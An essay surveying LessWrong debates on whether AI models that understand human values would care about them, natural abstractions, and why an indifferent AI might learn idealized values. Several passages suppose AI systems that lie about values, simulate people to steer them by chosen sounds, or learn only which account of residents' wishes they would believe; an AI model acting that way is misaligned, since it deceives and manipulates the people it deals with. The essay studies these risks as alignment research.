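In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the online forum LessWrong that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made one supposedly hard part of alignment look easier. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had often stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that measures how good any outcome is. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 can usually judge sensibly whether an outcome is good, nearly as reliably as an average person, so its answers could serve as that function. He distinguished this from an AI that merely understands human values, since such an AI might lie about them or say nothing. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that Yudkowsky had ever expected AI to be unable to understand them.

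Much of the reply was still about the difference between understanding what people want and caring about it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of, and that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Soares cited his earlier paper, which says that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

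Bensinger came closer to Barnett's point by asking what problem a system solves by consulting an AI about what is good, when it could already have consulted a person. Other commenters answered a similar comparison by saying that a person on the phone would lack context and be far too slow to ask about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that decides.

That is an advantage, and Barnett was right that a function you can query differs from hard-to-access knowledge inside an AI. But whether the function is good enough depends on how hard a system searches for outcomes that the function rates highly. One commenter objected that GPT-4's answers are only a stand-in for human values, because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

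Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the model mistakenly rates above every good plan. If you ask it about ten plans, the chance that they include such a disaster is about 0.1 percent. A system that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about 100 such disasters and choose one of them. An average person's ratings would fail in the same way. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgment than a human's. He seems right about an assistant that carries out ordinary requests, but the demand is reasonable if a far more capable system will maximize the ratings.

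### What people say and what they would conclude

A commenter on the argument concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after ideal reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 or a random stranger can give you the first kind of answer. The commenter thought that working out the second would require new concepts and new moral arguments, which is about as hard as original work in science and was far beyond GPT-4. Barnett agreed that a full solution to Yudkowsky's problem would involve idealized values, but he saw GPT-4 as substantial progress toward an AI that carries out limited tasks safely.

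This explains much of the disagreement, but neither meaning covers what would make people stop an AI. Ruth has never thought about the flooding, so she can't tell you that she objects to it, but she wouldn't need ideal reflection to object once she knew.

In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI could do the original thinking. When Barnett pressed Soares for a prediction, Soares described a test he didn't expect the next models to pass. A model would be trained only on text from 1990 or earlier, and would have to come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He considered this test only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

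By late 2026, AI models had solved major open problems in mathematics. A model that can do this is probably inventive enough to come up with new moral arguments. It might still be much worse at moral reflection than at proofs, because a computer can check a proof, but there is no similar way to check whether someone has reflected well.

Even so, there is now more reason to doubt that an AI would be motivated to work out our idealized values than that it could. One participant in the dispute argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong goals. But only some false beliefs about people have consequences for the AI, since it loses nothing by being wrong about a conclusion Ruth never reaches.

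### Whether many learners would find human values

A motive to learn human values would matter less if any good predictor ended up representing them anyway. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tries to formalize abstraction, made a case for this in *Alignment By Default*.

He begins by conceding that prediction alone isn't enough. A simulation of every molecule in a town would predict everything the residents do, and it would contain their values, but nothing in it would identify them. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest. Yet neural networks trained to predict often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

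Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, meaning a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. An oak's height affects what someone across a field can see, but the position of one of its molecules makes no predictable difference to that person, because random motion in the air between them obscures its effect. A system that can't keep track of every molecule has to rely on summaries like this, so very different systems should arrive at the same ones. Wentworth thought human values were probably part of the natural summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictors would represent those values in some simple way.

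He has since narrowed the claim. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but he is unsure whether human values themselves are. An AI would very likely have concepts of the park, the dog and a flooded kitchen. But it could have those concepts without knowing how much Ruth cares about each, let alone how much she would care after reflecting.

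One commenter says human values could be natural in two ways. They could be like a sphere, a concept most alien civilizations would have. Or they could be like the exact shape of a human body, which hardly any would think of on their own, though any that dealt with humans would soon have a mental shorthand for it. The commenter thinks they are like the body, so an AI dealing with people would form a concept of whatever people mean by "human values". This seems right, but in everyday life people mostly use the phrase to mean what they want now and the moral rules they already accept.

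Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's concepts would match ours even that well. In 2024 Wentworth wrote *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* to identify where they disagreed, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI might well have a concept like our "electron". He expects larger differences where a concept depends on how the mind using it works. For example, an AI that has nothing like effort may have no category for things that are easy or hard to understand. He thinks human values depend heavily on concepts of this kind. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right about how alien an AI's concepts would be.

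The objection is somewhat weaker when the AI is predicting people, because it must then also predict their sense of effort. Another commenter tentatively goes further, suggesting that such an AI would also represent what people would value on reflection. People often try to say what they would want if they were more consistent and had thought harder, and they mostly fail. Their attempts are easier to predict if you know what they are aiming at, just as students' mistakes on a math problem are easier to predict if you know the correct answer. Someone who knows that 17 × 24 is 408, and that a student forgets to carry the 2, can predict that the student will write 388.

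This gives even an indifferent predictor some reason to learn about idealized values, but probably not much. You can also predict the student's answer of 388 by doing the sum as the student does, mistake included, without finding out that the right answer is 408. The sum has that right answer whatever the student does, but Ruth's reflection might end with her keeping the park or selling it, depending on which argument she hears first. If so, her attempts to say what she would ultimately want don't approximate any single answer.

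A sufficiently powerful AI might not use our concepts to steer us at all. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* imagines an AI that simulates people physically, as Dennett's Martian does, to test different sounds from its speaker, then emits whichever ones lead to the outcome it wants. Another commenter expects that predicting the world much better than people do would require very different concepts, but that the AI could still reconstruct our way of thinking. It could then work out what we value when it needed to. It seems unlikely that an AI would fail to grasp our concepts altogether, since it would be unable to learn from our books and would have to redo most of science.

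Even if an AI represents human values simply, its makers still have to find that representation, and *Alignment By Default* admits that nobody knows what sort of thing to look for. The AI might separately represent what Ruth wants, what she says she wants and what her neighbors would call decent. One commenter compares us to a thermostat, which you could describe as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at a certain temperature. The thermostat's workings don't determine which description is right, so choosing one requires interpretation.

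Wentworth describes limits on how much labeled examples could help. Suppose people rate various towns' decisions without being told about any floods that followed. If there are only a few rough ratings, the simplest thing in the AI's model that fits them may be what people value. With more ratings, "what raters approve of, given what they have heard" will fit better, and the AI will learn that instead. The ratings have to be good enough to point the AI toward values but too noisy for it to learn how people produce the ratings. Wentworth concedes that there may be no such middle ground. A more capable AI would presumably need fewer ratings to distinguish values from raters' approval, which would make the middle ground smaller.

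### Why an indifferent AI might learn more than it needs for control

An AI that needs people and can't overpower them may have to bargain with them. Wentworth, describing how things could go wrong, expects superhuman AIs to leave people with "basically-zero bargaining power" unless the AIs share our interests. But before that, there could be a long period in which an AI needs land that people own, power stations they run or courts they control.

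For a single deal, it is enough to know what the other side wants now and the least they would accept, but that is not enough for a deal that lasts for generations. Suppose an AI wants to lease the park for 100 years, and each year is worth 1 to it. It can pay the town a lump sum, at a cost of 10, or a share of its earnings, at a cost of 25. Residents would accept either today, but they might later see the lump sum as a swindle. If they do, there is an even chance that they will end the lease after 50 years, which gives the AI an expected loss of 25.

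| What residents come to think of the lump sum | Value of paying a lump sum | Value of sharing earnings |
|---|---|---|
| It was fair | 90 | 75 |
| It was a swindle | 65 | 75 |

If the AI thinks the two rows equally likely, it should pay the lump sum, for an average of 77.5. If it knew how the town's moral views would develop, it would choose the better offer each time and average 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5, which is 5 more.

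Long bargains therefore reward an AI for predicting what residents will actually come to think, if the residents can still break the deal. The AI could also offer to renegotiate every ten years, so that it wouldn't have to predict so far ahead.

People could give an AI a reason to learn their idealized values by making those values part of a deal. For example, a town might lease a site to an AI only if it agreed to run the site as residents would want after careful reflection. If residents could tell whether the AI had kept its word, it would have to find out what they would want. Otherwise, it would only have to learn which account of those wishes they would believe.

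A superintelligence might also learn our idealized values simply because it could do so with very little effort. Suppose that simulating Ruth's reflection takes computing time worth a dollar, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that the result will ever earn the AI $100. The result is worth 10 cents on average, so the AI doesn't run the simulation. If the same simulation came to take only a cent's worth of computing time, it would. (The cent stands for whatever else the AI could have done with that time, so an AI with many other projects might still have better uses for it.)

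This argument works best for knowledge that follows easily from what the AI has already learned, including things it picked up from human text but didn't need. It works less well for long reflection, because even an AI that simulated thousands of ways Ruth might reflect would have no reason to work out which ones count as reflecting well.
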